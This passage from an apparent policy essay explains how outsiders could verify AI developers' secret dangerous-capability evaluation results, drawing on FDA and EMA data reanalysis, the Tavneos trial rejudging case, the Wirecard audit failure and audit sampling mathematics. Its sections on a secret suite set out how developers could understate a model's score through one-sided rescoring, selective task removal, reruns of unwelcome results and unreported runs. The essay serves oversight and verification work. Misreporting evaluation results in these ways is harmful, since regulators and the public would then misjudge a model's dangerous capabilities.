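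The two sides agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about how much weight to give an explanation that someone found after seeing the results, and rerunning the numbers can't settle that. The data still helped, because the FDA published both reviews and outsiders could see that the dispute depended on a few specific judgements about dosing and fast decliners. Someone checking an AI evaluation suite could likewise agree with the developer about the result of every run and still disagree about whether ten minutes per task was a fair limit.

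### Europe's pilot and Japan's rule

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has long been able to ask for patient-level data. But according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies normally submit either summaries or patients' records as PDF listings, which are hard to analyse. An assessor can't easily recalculate results from a PDF listing of 2,000 patients, for example.

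EMA began a pilot in September 2022 to test what its assessors would gain from having the raw data from clinical studies. By December 2023 it covered five applications, all from companies that had volunteered. The interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, is favourable. In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents saw added value in having the data when an application arrives, and 93% of those asked about using the data to choose which hospitals to inspect saw added value in that.

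These figures measure opinion. The 83% includes every respondent who saw value in at least one of several areas, from better-informed decisions to smoother teamwork. The report does not give the number of respondents, how often an analyst's result differed from the company's, or how often a reanalysis changed a decision. The last two would be much better measures of whether the data help regulators catch errors. Companies with untidy data also had little reason to volunteer.

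The pilot's practical findings are probably more useful to anyone setting up a similar system. EMA found that Europe's national agencies had limited knowledge of the data standards, and it identified a need for more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in modelling how drugs act in the body. The pilot was meant to compare analysis by national agencies, EMA's own staff and a contractor, but by the end of 2023 only the agencies and the contractor had done any. Using a contractor risked being inflexible if the deadlines and the list of analyses were set beforehand, which matters because a reanalysis often raises questions that nobody foresaw. EMA found no evidence that the extra work had impaired its assessments.

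The interim report recommended extending the pilot, and by June 2025 EMA had extended it until further notice. Psarelli (2025) told industry representatives in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* that the pilot had reached ten applications by then. The agency is considering simple checks and charts for all applications, and deeper work when an application is complicated or a company does not cooperate. It does not expect to reanalyse everything.

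New EU legislation sets a deadline for this work. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, the new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028. In a compromise text of the directive, the Council of the EU (2026) required companies to submit "supportive raw data" with their trial results. The text refers to other articles for the terms, so this phrase alone does not oblige every company to file complete datasets on the first day. The European Commission's original proposal did include that obligation, with routine submission for each new application. Much will depend on the guidance, which EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* schedules for the transition period before 2028.

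Japan moved much earlier. Its regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, began accepting standardised patient-level data with new drug applications in October 2016 and made the data compulsory in April 2020. Like the FDA, it runs its own analyses on the data.

### How often a second look changes the answer

Comparing journal articles with the FDA's reviews of the same trials gives the best evidence of what public accounts leave out. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 164 trials submitted to support the effectiveness of 33 new drugs approved in 2001 and 2002. Researchers had published 128 (78%) by mid-2007, and trials with favourable results were more likely to be published. The papers omitted 20 of the 43 primary outcomes in the FDA files that did not favour the drug.

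Rising and colleagues could compare the conclusion in the FDA review with the one in the paper for 99 trials. Reassuringly, the conclusion was the same in 90 of them (91%). In the other nine, the paper's conclusion was more favourable to the drug. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all nine favouring the drug would be 1 in 512, so these changes were very unlikely to be random errors.

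Reporting was worse for antidepressants. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues examined 74 trials in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files.

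Neither comparison directly measures how many errors the FDA finds by rerunning analyses. The sponsors had already given the agency the unfavourable results, and much of the gap arose in writing the papers. Both studies looked only at drugs the FDA approved. They do show how much a public account can differ from a confidential file that readers can't see. People reading an AI system card are usually in the same position.

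Published reanalyses give more direct evidence, but from a skewed sample. Ebrahim and colleagues, in *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (2014), searched the medical literature and found only 37. Of these, 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original about who should be treated. That rate can't be generalised to all trials, because researchers tend to reanalyse trials they already find suspicious or interesting, and journals have little reason to publish a reanalysis that confirms the original result.

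Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent researchers. Nine of the 13 changed conclusions favored treating more patients, and only one favored treating fewer. That looks more like original teams finding further uses for their own data than outsiders catching mistakes.

Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this problem by choosing the trials before knowing whether anything was wrong with them. They asked for the data behind 37 trials in two journals that required authors to share data. They obtained usable data for 17, so they could not check the other 20. They fully reproduced the primary outcomes of 14. Two more contained errors that left the conclusions much the same, and one paper described its methods too vaguely to check. This suggests that miscalculation seldom changes a trial's conclusions, at least among teams willing to share their data.

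Checkers of AI evaluations should either choose the sample themselves or check every claim above a certain level of importance. If developers decide which suites to open, the results will provide little evidence about the suites that stay closed.

### Four ways to rerun a secret suite

A checker can repeat an AI evaluation more thoroughly than a regulator can repeat a trial, because the checker can run the test on the model again, whereas nobody can give the heart drug to the same patients a second time under the same conditions. The check can go to four levels of depth.

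| Step | What the checker needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | A table of all 400 attempts and the rules for counting them | Arithmetic slips, undeclared exclusions | False entries in the table |
| Rescore the saved outputs | The model's saved work, the tasks and the scoring program | Good solutions marked wrong, cheating marked right | Outputs that did not come from the stated model |
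| Rerun the model | The tasks, the test software and the model | Results that do not recur, a set-up that holds the model back | A badly chosen set of tasks |
| Run the checker's own tasks | The model and a good description of the suite | Contamination, an unrepresentative suite | Small errors in the original score |

**Recomputing the score** takes little work and exposes few secrets. The developer can replace task names with numbers and hand over one row per attempt, with the start and finish times, exit status and score. It should also send equivalents of the FDA's definition file and reviewer's guide. The exit status is essential because it shows which attempts crashed. If the table contains only passes and failures, the developer has already counted 40 crashes as failures, and the checker will get 184 out of 400 without noticing anything odd. With the exit status, the checker can work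 out in minutes that the model passed 51.1% of the tasks it finished.

**Rescoring the outputs** takes more work, because the checker has to judge whether each solution deserved its mark. Scoring programs sometimes reject valid solutions and accept faulty ones. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers examine part of SWE-bench, a public test in which models repair real software. They flagged 61% of the tasks they reviewed because the scoring tests might reject a valid solution. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found 345 faulty repairs that the original scoring had accepted.

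A developer that welcomes a low score may disallow passes that relied on a shortcut but not correct failures that were scored wrongly. The score is then too low, even though each correction the developer made is right. The checker should therefore rescore both the passes and the failures.

**Rerunning the model** tests whether the saved outputs are typical of what it produces. Large models rarely produce identical work twice, so the checker can't expect to get 184 again. If the attempts are independent and equally difficult, the gap between two honest runs has a standard deviation of about 14. A rerun that scored 205 would therefore be over the danger line without showing that the original count was false. But if the model always passes or always fails many of the tasks, honest runs vary less, and a gap of 21 could be strong evidence that something had changed. The checker needs several runs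 to tell these situations apart.

A checker with access to the model can also improve the set-up by doubling the time limit or supplying better tools. This tests the claim more severely than an exact repeat, which reproduces any weakness in the developer's elicitation. The checker should keep the two sets of results separate, or the developer could reasonably complain that the checker had changed the test.

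**Running the checker's own tasks** shows whether the result holds beyond the 400 tasks the developer chose. The checker needs little confidential material, only access to the model, a description of the suite and perhaps a few sample tasks. The hard part is matching the difficulty, which the checker can test by running an older model on both sets of tasks. If the older model scores about 30% on both, while the new model scores 46% on the secret suite and 60% on the checker's tasks, the secret suite would seem to understate the new model's ability.

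The GSM1k experiment used fresh problems to test for inflated scores. When the ability being tested is dangerous, fresh problems are at least as useful for finding deflated scores, but collecting them takes a lot of work. Each task in OpenAI's debugging suite took experienced researchers hours or days to solve, and an outside body would struggle to collect hundreds of comparable problems without access to a company's research.

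### How many crashed runs would sink the claim

A tipping-point analysis of the running example needs only the table of attempts. The claim fails if 16 of the 40 crashed runs (40%) would have succeeded.

The model passed 51.1% of the tasks it finished, well above that tipping point. If the crashes happened at random, the claim is probably false. The table gives the odds under several assumptions about the crashed runs, which are treated as independent.

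| Assumed success rate in the 40 crashed runs | Expected total | Chance that the total reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 192 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 196 | 12% |
| 40% | 200 | 56% |
| 51.1%, the same as in finished runs | 204 | 94% |

To bring the chance down to about 5%, the developer would have to show that the model would have solved only about 27% of the crashed tasks, roughly half its usual rate. This could be true, because long, difficult tasks give the software more time to fail, and crashes may therefore be concentrated among tasks the model would not have solved anyway. An earlier model's results on the same 40 tasks would help test this explanation. If that model solved them about as often as the rest of the suite, the explanation looks weak.

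Errors found by rescoring change the tipping point. If the scoring program wrongly failed six correct solutions, the total rises to 190 and only ten crashed runs need to succeed to reach 200. If it wrongly passed five solutions that cheated, the total falls to 179 and the claim survives unless at least 21 crashed runs would have succeeded. This also slightly lowers the success rate in finished runs, so the chance of reaching 200 falls from 94% to about 42%. A few scoring errors can therefore matter as much as the argument over crashes, which is another reason to check the passes and failures together.

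The cause of each crash also matters. If a server failed, the model never had a fair attempt, and the developer should run the task again. If the model's own program used up all the memory, the crash was arguably a real failure. Suppose the model's programs caused 15 of the 40 crashes. Then 16 of the remaining 25 runs would have to succeed, a rate of 64%, and the chance of that at the model's usual rate is about 14%. The public claim could therefore depend on what caused 15 crashes, which a checker can establish only from the original run logs.

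## Tracing results back to what happened

A rerun can't detect changes someone made to the data before handing it over. Suppose the model in the running example solved 204 tasks, but an engineer changed 20 of the passes to failures in both the results table and the saved outputs. A checker would get 184 whether they counted the passes in the table or rescored the outputs.

Checkers therefore trace figures back to the source record, which is the first record of an event, such as a hospital chart, a bank statement or a raw run log. They can catch altered or invented results by checking each entry in the results table against its log. To catch omitted runs, they have to start from the logs and look for each run in the table.

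### Inspecting the hospitals

A large trial may run at 200 hospitals, and the FDA usually inspects only a few. Its reviewers tend to choose hospitals that enrolled many patients, because errors there affect the result most, and hospitals whose results look unusually good. They also consider complaints, high numbers of dropouts or rule violations, doctors with a financial interest in the drug, and problems at earlier inspections.

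At the hospital, inspectors compare the sponsor's data with charts, laboratory reports and pharmacy records. If the sponsor's file lists a blood pressure of 150 over 90 for patient 1047 at week 8, the chart should show the same reading on the same date. Inspectors also check that the patient existed, consented and met the entry rules, and that the sponsor was told about any side effects recorded in the chart.

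In 2002 FDA inspectors visited a doctor in Alabama who had enrolled more than 400 people in a safety study of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other doctor in the study. The manufacturer was paying her $400 per patient. She had made up much of the data, and a court later sentenced her to 57 months in prison. A statistician with only the dataset could easily have taken her patients for real ones.

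Inspectors also use audit trails. Since 1997, FDA rules have required electronic trial records to carry an automatic, time-stamped log of who entered, changed or deleted each item, with the old value still readable. If a nurse changes "chest pain" to "indigestion", the log keeps both entries, along with the nurse's name and the time. Most changes correct typing errors. Inspectors look for suspicious patterns, such as a burst of changes just after unblinding or changes that nearly all favour the drug.

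An inspection of a hospital can only check what happened there. The data then pass through contractors, expert committees and the sponsor's own offices, where people can change the result without altering patients' medical records.

### Asking the bank directly

When a company reports a large bank balance, its auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. The company authorises the bank to answer, but the auditor should find the bank's address independently, send the request and receive the reply directly. Auditors write to the company's customers in the same way to confirm how much those customers owe it. They also look for hidden debts by writing to banks and suppliers with which the company reports little or no balance.

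A confirmation is only as reliable as its source. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in cash that it said trustees were holding in Asia. For several years, it said much of this money was at a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank directly.

Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing its accounts were forgeries. EY refused to approve Wirecard's financial statements, and Wirecard admitted that the money, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days. EY had collected documents that looked like outside evidence, but Wirecard or people working with it had controlled where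 those documents came from.

### Two database locks in fifteen days

A recount or a hospital visit would not have uncovered what happened in the main trial of Tavneos (avacopan), a drug for a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. ChemoCentryx, which Amgen bought in 2022, developed the drug. The trial, ADVOCATE, randomly assigned 331 patients to Tavneos or a tapering course of the steroid prednisone, on top of standard treatment. Its primary endpoints were remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. In 2016, the FDA had told ChemoCentryx that it would not consider approval unless Tavneos beat prednisone at week 52.

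Patients counted as in remission only if they had no active disease and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Steroids for another condition, such as an allergic reaction, did not rule a patient out. These cases can require judgement, so a committee that did not know which drug each patient was taking decided who was in remission.

The FDA described what followed in its *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), a letter dated 27 April 2026. The version in the Federal Register includes the company's emails. After its final checks, Medpace, the contractor that managed the data, locked and unblinded the database on 5 November 2019. Amgen (2026) reported in its reply to the FDA that 104 of 166 patients on Tavneos (62.7%) were in sustained remission at week 52, against 90 of 164 on prednisone (54.9%). Chance alone would produce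 a gap this large about 10% of the time, so the trial had not shown that Tavneos was superior.

ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer received the results on 8 November and the next day asked the director of biostatistics to verify them, adding, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." Medpace checked the committee's decisions against the paper forms and found nothing wrong. An outside statistician validated the analysis.

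The two executives then searched the unblinded data for patients with no active disease whom the committee had nevertheless marked as not in remission. They picked nine patients, six on Tavneos and three on prednisone. On 13 November the statistician recalculated the result, assuming that five of the six Tavneos patients would move into sustained remission, and reported that it would be significant. The company sent the nine cases to the committee's chair the next day.

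The chair, who still did not know which treatment each patient had been given, reclassified five of the six Tavneos patients as being in sustained remission. None of the three prednisone patients could have changed the week-52 result, because two had left the trial early and the third had used steroids in a way that ruled out sustained remission.

Medpace locked the database again on 20 November. Tavneos now had 109 sustained remissions, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance had dropped to 1.3%. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only this second result. Rerunning the analysis on the submitted data would have produced the same result, and the hospital charts would have matched the file because nobody had altered the charts.

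The FDA nearly found out in December 2020, when its reviewers, concerned that ChemoCentryx might have chosen its analysis after seeing the data, asked for the date of unblinding. The company replied by referring to "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019". In its study report, it disclosed minor corrections to an organ damage score after the lock, but not the rejudging of the nine patients. A reviewer with the database's audit trail would have had a good chance of spotting changes to the primary endpoint between the two locks.

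The FDA's primary review team did not know about the first result and still did not recommend approval. A panel of 18 outside advisers was split. The director of the responsible division supported approval, and the apparent superiority at week 52 was a key factor in that decision. The FDA approved Tavneos on 7 October 2021.

### A shareholder lawsuit

The information came out through a lawsuit over the company's share price. Shareholders sued ChemoCentryx for securities fraud in May 2021, after the FDA's doubts about the drug were aired at the advisers' meeting. On 29 May 2025, they filed a report by their expert witness, Marc Walton, which described the first analysis and the selection of the nine patients. The FDA learned of the report and asked Amgen for the records in July 2025. Amgen confirmed the main facts in August, more than three years after approval.

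The shareholders lost their suit against ChemoCentryx a week before Amgen replied to the FDA, and the court's opinion did not address the allegations about the data. The lawsuit had still produced internal documents that the drug application had not. This was fortunate for the FDA, but regulators can't count on such lawsuits, because many companies have no shareholders with both a grievance and the money to sue.

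### Amgen's defence

Amgen calls it unfortunate that ChemoCentryx did not tell the FDA about the rejudging, and says it learned of this only through the lawsuit. But it denies that anyone manipulated the data. Amgen says the committee had misapplied the trial's rules by marking some patients as not in remission because they had taken steroids for other conditions, which the rules allowed, while counting others who had done the same as in remission. It says the committee had also overlooked unscheduled visits that fell within the permitted dates, and that one patient's result appeared to be a data-entry error. Amgen stresses that the chair judged the cases blind and that staff recorded the changes in the trial's files.

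Its best evidence dates from October 2019, before anyone knew the results. Medpace had already queried four of the nine patients, and the chief medical officer had agreed that they could count as in remission, but nobody sent their cases back to the committee then. Only two of the five changes that turned the week-52 result involved these patients, because one of the four was on prednisone and another did not end up in sustained remission.

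The other three changes include the data-entry error and a patient whom the chief medical officer had classed as a non-responder before unblinding. The FDA sees that reversal as a sign of bias. Amgen replies that independent specialists later also judged this patient to be in sustained remission.

The FDA also argues that the committee's charter barred any rejudging after unblinding, while Amgen says that the relevant passage covers only one type of listing. Amgen also points out that the guidance the FDA cites on reporting such changes did not take effect until 2025. The date may help Amgen's legal case, but it has little bearing on whether the result is reliable.

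The FDA's more serious objection is to how the executives searched for errors. After learning that the trial had failed, they looked for patients wrongly counted as failures, using a method that could not find patients wrongly counted as successes. The total could therefore be biased even if every correction was right.

To address the doubts, Amgen paid for the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the primary endpoints again, using specialists who did not know which treatment each patient had received. The table compares their week-52 result with the earlier ones, using Amgen's counts. Amgen gives one-sided probabilities, so the last column shows them doubled for comparison with the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

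| Version of the data | In sustained remission on prednisone | In sustained remission on Tavneos | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 104 of 166 (62.7%) | 10.3% |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 109 of 166 (65.7%) | 1.3% |
| Without the five changed patients | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 104 of 161 (64.6%) | 2.6% |
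| Duke's judgement, 2026 | 86 of 164 (52.4%) | 102 of 166 (61.4%) | 5.6% |

Leaving out the five disputed patients keeps the result significant, but it favors Tavneos. ChemoCentryx had picked them out because they counted as failures, so excluding them removes five failures from the Tavneos group and none from the prednisone group. The exclusion in the Anturane trial was similarly lopsided.

The Duke figures are more informative because the specialists looked beyond the nine selected patients. They found fewer sustained remissions than the original committee in both groups, so they must have rejected some that the committee had accepted. The 2019 search could not find errors of this type. Duke's results support the claim that Tavneos is noninferior to prednisone at weeks 26 and 52, meaning that it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance (here 20 percentage points). They narrowly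 fail to show superiority at week 52.

Noninferiority would still matter to patients, because steroids can cause diabetes, fractures and other harm. Amgen reports that the median patient on Tavneos took over 80% less steroid than the median patient on prednisone. But the FDA has identified 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably linked to Tavneos, eight of them fatal.

The FDA argues that no new analysis can rescue the trial, because each one is another opportunity to get a positive result by chance. Amgen's statistician answers that rejudging patients under the original rules does not test a new hypothesis. This answer is unconvincing for the 2019 rejudging, because the company probably would not have looked for errors if the first result had been positive. It is stronger for the Duke exercise, although Amgen commissioned that one, too, because the earlier result was in doubt.

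Amgen also lists drugs that the FDA approved with the help of rejudged results. For the osteoporosis drug Tymlos, specialists reassessed every fracture after discrepancies were found. For a wider use of the heart drug Entresto, the FDA requested that a new committee reassess all 566 hospitalisations for heart failure that the first committee had rejected. These cases show that rejudging is sometimes legitimate, but both reassessments covered a whole class of events, and the FDA knew about them when it made its decisions.

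### Withdrawn in Europe, on sale in the United States

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its paper on the trial on 29 June 2026. Regulators outside the United States have mostly reached the same view of the evidence. EMA's *Tavneos* (2026) describes the data the agency originally received as "incorrect and misleading" and the later evidence as insufficient. On 25 June, the agency's committee recommended revoking the drug's authorisation, and the European Commission issued a binding decision on 4 August.

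The British regulator, MHRA (2026), barred new patients from starting avacopan as of 1 September and intends to revoke its licence on 1 March 2027. Health Canada announced in *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* that it would remove the drug from the market but allow existing patients to receive it until 22 May 2027.

The American procedure is slower. The FDA's drug centre asked Amgen in January 2026 to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen refused. The April letter proposed withdrawal for lack of evidence that the drug works and for untrue statements in the application. In July, Amgen asked the agency to drop the proposal, rule in the company's favour or hold a hearing before an advisory committee.

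The FDA Commissioner decides whether to hold a hearing and then whether to withdraw approval, according to the agency's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*. Tavneos stays on sale in the meantime unless Amgen removes it. American regulators were still considering the proposal on 31 August, according to Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*. Amgen (2026) reported Tavneos sales of $150 million for the second quarter, 36% more than a year earlier.

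### The same moves in a secret suite

An AI developer could change its test results in similar ways and might be able to defend each change. Suppose the model in the running example first scored 208, above the threshold of 200, and the staff who saw the total then looked for errors.

After seeing a total of 208 passes, staff check only those passes for forbidden shortcuts and disqualify 12, which lowers the score to 196. If they had also rescored the 192 failures, they might have found ten correct solutions that the scoring program wrongly rejected, which would have raised the score to 206.

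**Dropping "broken" tasks.** There is good reason to remove a task if its answer leaked into the model's training, since the model will probably pass it, or if the task is impossible, since the model will fail it. If staff look only for leaks and remove 20 tasks that the model passed, the score becomes 188 out of 380, or 49.5%. If they look only for impossible tasks and remove 20 that it failed, the score becomes 208 out of 380, or 54.7%. The developer can therefore put the score above or below the threshold by choosing which fault to look for.

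**Rerunning only unwelcome results.** Suppose that 40 of the 208 passes are on tasks the model solves half the time. Staff blame a slow server, rerun those 40 and keep the new results. About 20 will now fail, which reduces the total to about 188. If staff had also rerun 40 failures on such tasks, about 20 would have passed and the total would have stayed near 208.

A checker who receives only the final table will find nothing wrong in any of these cases. The checker needs to know whether the people who chose what to revisit had seen the total, and whether they treated passes and failures alike. The developer should also disclose the first total and explain every change since. A developer that did this could easily defend honest corrections, as ChemoCentryx might have if it had told the FDA about both locks.

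### Records that would reveal the changes

A developer could keep most of the necessary records automatically, but it has to set up the record-keeping before the test. The people who run the evaluation must not be able to edit the records.

| Record | What it contains | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only run logs | Every attempt, including crashes and reruns, with the model version, start and finish times and full output | Altered results, missing attempts, reruns of selected tasks |
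| Dated changes to tasks and scoring code | The old and new versions, who made each change, when and why | Rescoring or removal of tasks after the first total |
| Records of access to scores | Who opened individual results or the total, and when | Corrections by people who knew which result they needed |
| Computing-use records | Which jobs ran on which machines, for how long and with which model | Whole runs that nobody reported |

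In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 57, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An insider could recalculate all those codes, so the developer should send the latest code to an outside party every day. The altered log would then no longer match the codes the outside party had already received.

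This protects an entry only after it is logged. It can't show that the entry was true when written, or that the team logged every run. A checker should therefore take a sample of attempts from the table, open their logs and compare each log with the model's saved work.

Programmers keep dated histories of their code, but common tools let an author set the date of a change or rewrite the history. The checker should use a copy of the history that is stored on a server and that the evaluation team can't alter. Comparing this copy with the log of who saw the scores would answer the question that the FDA asked in 2020. If the total score was first opened at 14:00 on Tuesday and someone changed the scoring program two hours later, the developer has to explain the change.

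Access records can't show whether one engineer has told another the score. It would be better to hide the total until staff have settled every disputed task. The test software could collect results without adding them up, and reviewers could examine disputed work without knowing its score. The developer would then lock the results and reveal the total, as in a well-run drug trial. Errors would still turn up later, but everyone would know that they were corrected after the total was revealed.

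Computing records are the nearest equivalent to a bank's confirmation. If each of the 400 tasks takes two machine-hours, one full run takes 800. If the records show 4,000 machine-hours on the same model and test software, the developer may have run the suite five times. Debugging and abandoned runs could also explain part of the difference, so the figure is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that there were hidden runs. Because a team could disguise a test as some other job, the records should identify the model and software as well as the hours.

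The evaluation team should not hold these records. The developer's finance or infrastructure staff would be better, but they work for the same company and have some of the same incentives. If the developer rents its computers, the checker can ask the cloud provider for the records, as an auditor asks a client's bank, provided that neither the request nor the reply passes through the developer. A developer that owns its data centres has no such outside source, so the checker would need its own access to the system that assigns jobs to machines, starting before the first test run.

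## Deciding how many records to check

An expert might need two hours to tell from a run log whether the model really failed the task, so checking all 216 recorded failures in the running example could take 432 hours. Auditors have the same problem on a larger scale. A big company's accounts can contain millions of entries, and its auditor may compare only a few hundred of them with invoices, contracts and bank records. The auditor can draw a conclusion about the rest from those few hundred after deciding how large an error would matter and how much risk of missing such an error to accept.

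### How large an error matters

Materiality is the size of error that would change the decision of someone relying on the claim. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives $2 million for a company that earned $40 million. They also consider an error's effect, so a $50,000 mistake could be material at a company that barely made a profit, because correcting it would turn the profit into a loss.

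Several small errors can add up to a material one, so auditors set a limit for each account that is lower than the limit for the financial statements as a whole. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, calls this limit the "tolerable misstatement". It is the largest error an account could contain, on top of errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong.

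In the running example, an error is material if at least 16 successes were recorded as failures, because correcting 16 would raise the score to the threshold. If only 15 were misrecorded, the developer's records would be poor but its claim would still be true.

### Dividing up the risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Auditors break it into three parts:

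audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. An auditor can assess the first two but change only the third, by doing more or less work.

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, assumes that a material error is certain to arise (100%), and thinks the company's checks would miss it half the time (50%). Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10%. The PCAOB version of the model splits detection risk in two, because auditors also compare totals, such as whether sales rose in line with deliveries. If those comparisons would miss the error 30% of the time, the sample of individual records can have a 33% risk of missing it, so a fairly small sample is enough.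 If the auditor relies on neither the company's checks nor the comparisons, the sample's risk can be at most 5%.

These percentages are judgements, and a wrong one makes the result wrong. If the company's checks actually miss the error 90% of the time, the auditor who accepted a detection risk of 10% faces an audit risk of 9%. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent. That is doubtful in a fraud, because a manager who can override the company's checks can often forge the documents the auditor will look at.

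A developer with append-only logs and hidden totals could reasonably ask a checker to assume a lower control risk, but the checker would have to test those controls first. There is also a limit to how far controls should replace checking records. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards used in much of the world outside the United States, proposed letting auditors rely on tests of controls alone for some risks. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, auditors could do this only where inherent risk is not at the higher end of the range. A developer that benefits from staying below a danger threshold would seldom meet that condition.

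### Why 59 items can be enough

Suppose 5% of a company's invoices contain an error. One invoice picked at random has a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if the error rate were really that high. For an error rate *p*, this means

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

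With *p* at 5%, *n* is 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. The auditor needs 29 items for an error rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Audit firms commonly choose 90% or 95% confidence, and at 90% the sample for a 5% error rate falls from 59 items to 45.

The total number of invoices does not appear in the formula. A sample of 59 is about as informative for ten million invoices as for ten thousand, which is why auditors can audit very large companies. The total makes much difference only when the sample is a sizeable share of it.

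The PCAOB gives nearly the same figure as an example. An auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate exceeds 5%, while two or more errors may make the risk unacceptable. One error is harder to interpret, because if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no more than one error about 19% of the time. To allow for one error and reduce that chance to 5%, an auditor needs to check 93 items.

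US and international standards also allow auditors to choose samples by judgement, without a formula. The PCAOB expects a properly designed sample of this kind to be about as large as a good statistical one, or larger.

### Sampling dollars

When auditors count invoices, a $10 error carries the same weight as a $100,000 one. They can avoid this by sampling individual dollars instead. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, permits this method.

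Suppose customers owe a company $10 million, and the auditor can tolerate an error of $300,000, or 3%. Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the sample-size formula is roughly 3.0 ÷ *p*, where 3.0 is −ln(0.05) rounded. Here *p* is 0.03, so the auditor needs to check 100 items. If other evidence lets the auditor accept a sampling risk of 33%, the factor drops from 3.0 to 1.1, and the auditor needs to check only 37 items.

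To choose the 100 items, the auditor lists the invoices and numbers their dollars from 1 to 10 million. The auditor selects a random dollar from the first 100,000, say dollar 37,412, and every 100,000th dollar after it, then checks the whole invoice that contains each one. An invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be chosen, and one for $25,000 has a one-in-four chance.

This method works well for finding inflated amounts, but poorly for finding amounts that are too low. A debt of $90,000 recorded as $1,000 has only a 1% chance of selection. A low score on a dangerous ability can be understated in the same way. If some successes were wrongly recorded as failures, a checker has to sample the recorded failures to find them.

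### When an error turns up

When an auditor finds an error in a sample, the unchecked records probably contain more, so the auditor has to estimate the total error. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds that they are overstated by $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000.

With dollar sampling, the auditor projects the total error from the percentage error in each selected record. Suppose an invoice recorded at $20,000 should have been $15,000, an overstatement of 25%. Each selected dollar represents $100,000, so the projected error is $25,000. That is far below the $300,000 limit, but the auditor also has to allow for the chance that the sample understates the total error. At 95% confidence, the first error adds about 1.75 to the factor of 3.0, but here it adds only a quarter of that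 because the invoice was overstated by 25%. The upper bound on the total error rises from $300,000 to about $344,000, so the sample no longer supports the conclusion. Even one error has this effect when the auditor has chosen the smallest sample that works with none.

The auditor also looks for the cause of the errors. If most come from one warehouse, it may be best to check everything from that warehouse. Companies often say that an error was a one-off, but under IAASA's standard an auditor may accept this only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after doing extra work to become highly certain that it is true. An AI developer that blames a wrongly scored task on a one-off server fault should have to provide similar proof.

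If an auditor can't check an item in the planned way or by a suitable alternative, the international standard requires the auditor to count it as an error. The US standard allows the auditor to leave the item unexamined if counting it as an error would not change the conclusion. Similarly, when the claim is that a model is below a danger threshold, a task the model reportedly failed should count as a success if the log is missing, unless other evidence shows that the model failed.

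### Thirty-six logs

To test the developer's claim, a checker can number the 216 recorded failures, draw 36 at random and read their logs. If 16 of the 216 were really successes, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(200/216) × (199/215) × … × (165/181) ≈ 4.8%

The checker therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking 36 logs at two hours each takes 72 hours, instead of 432 hours for all 216 failures. The earlier formula would give 39 logs, but 36 are enough because they make up a sixth of the failures.

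The sample size depends heavily on how close the score is to the threshold. If the model had scored 100, the claim would be false only if the developer had misrecorded 100 of 300 failures, and checking eight logs would give the same confidence. If it had scored 195, the checker would need 92 logs. Developers whose models score just under a danger threshold should expect much more thorough checks than those whose models score far below it.

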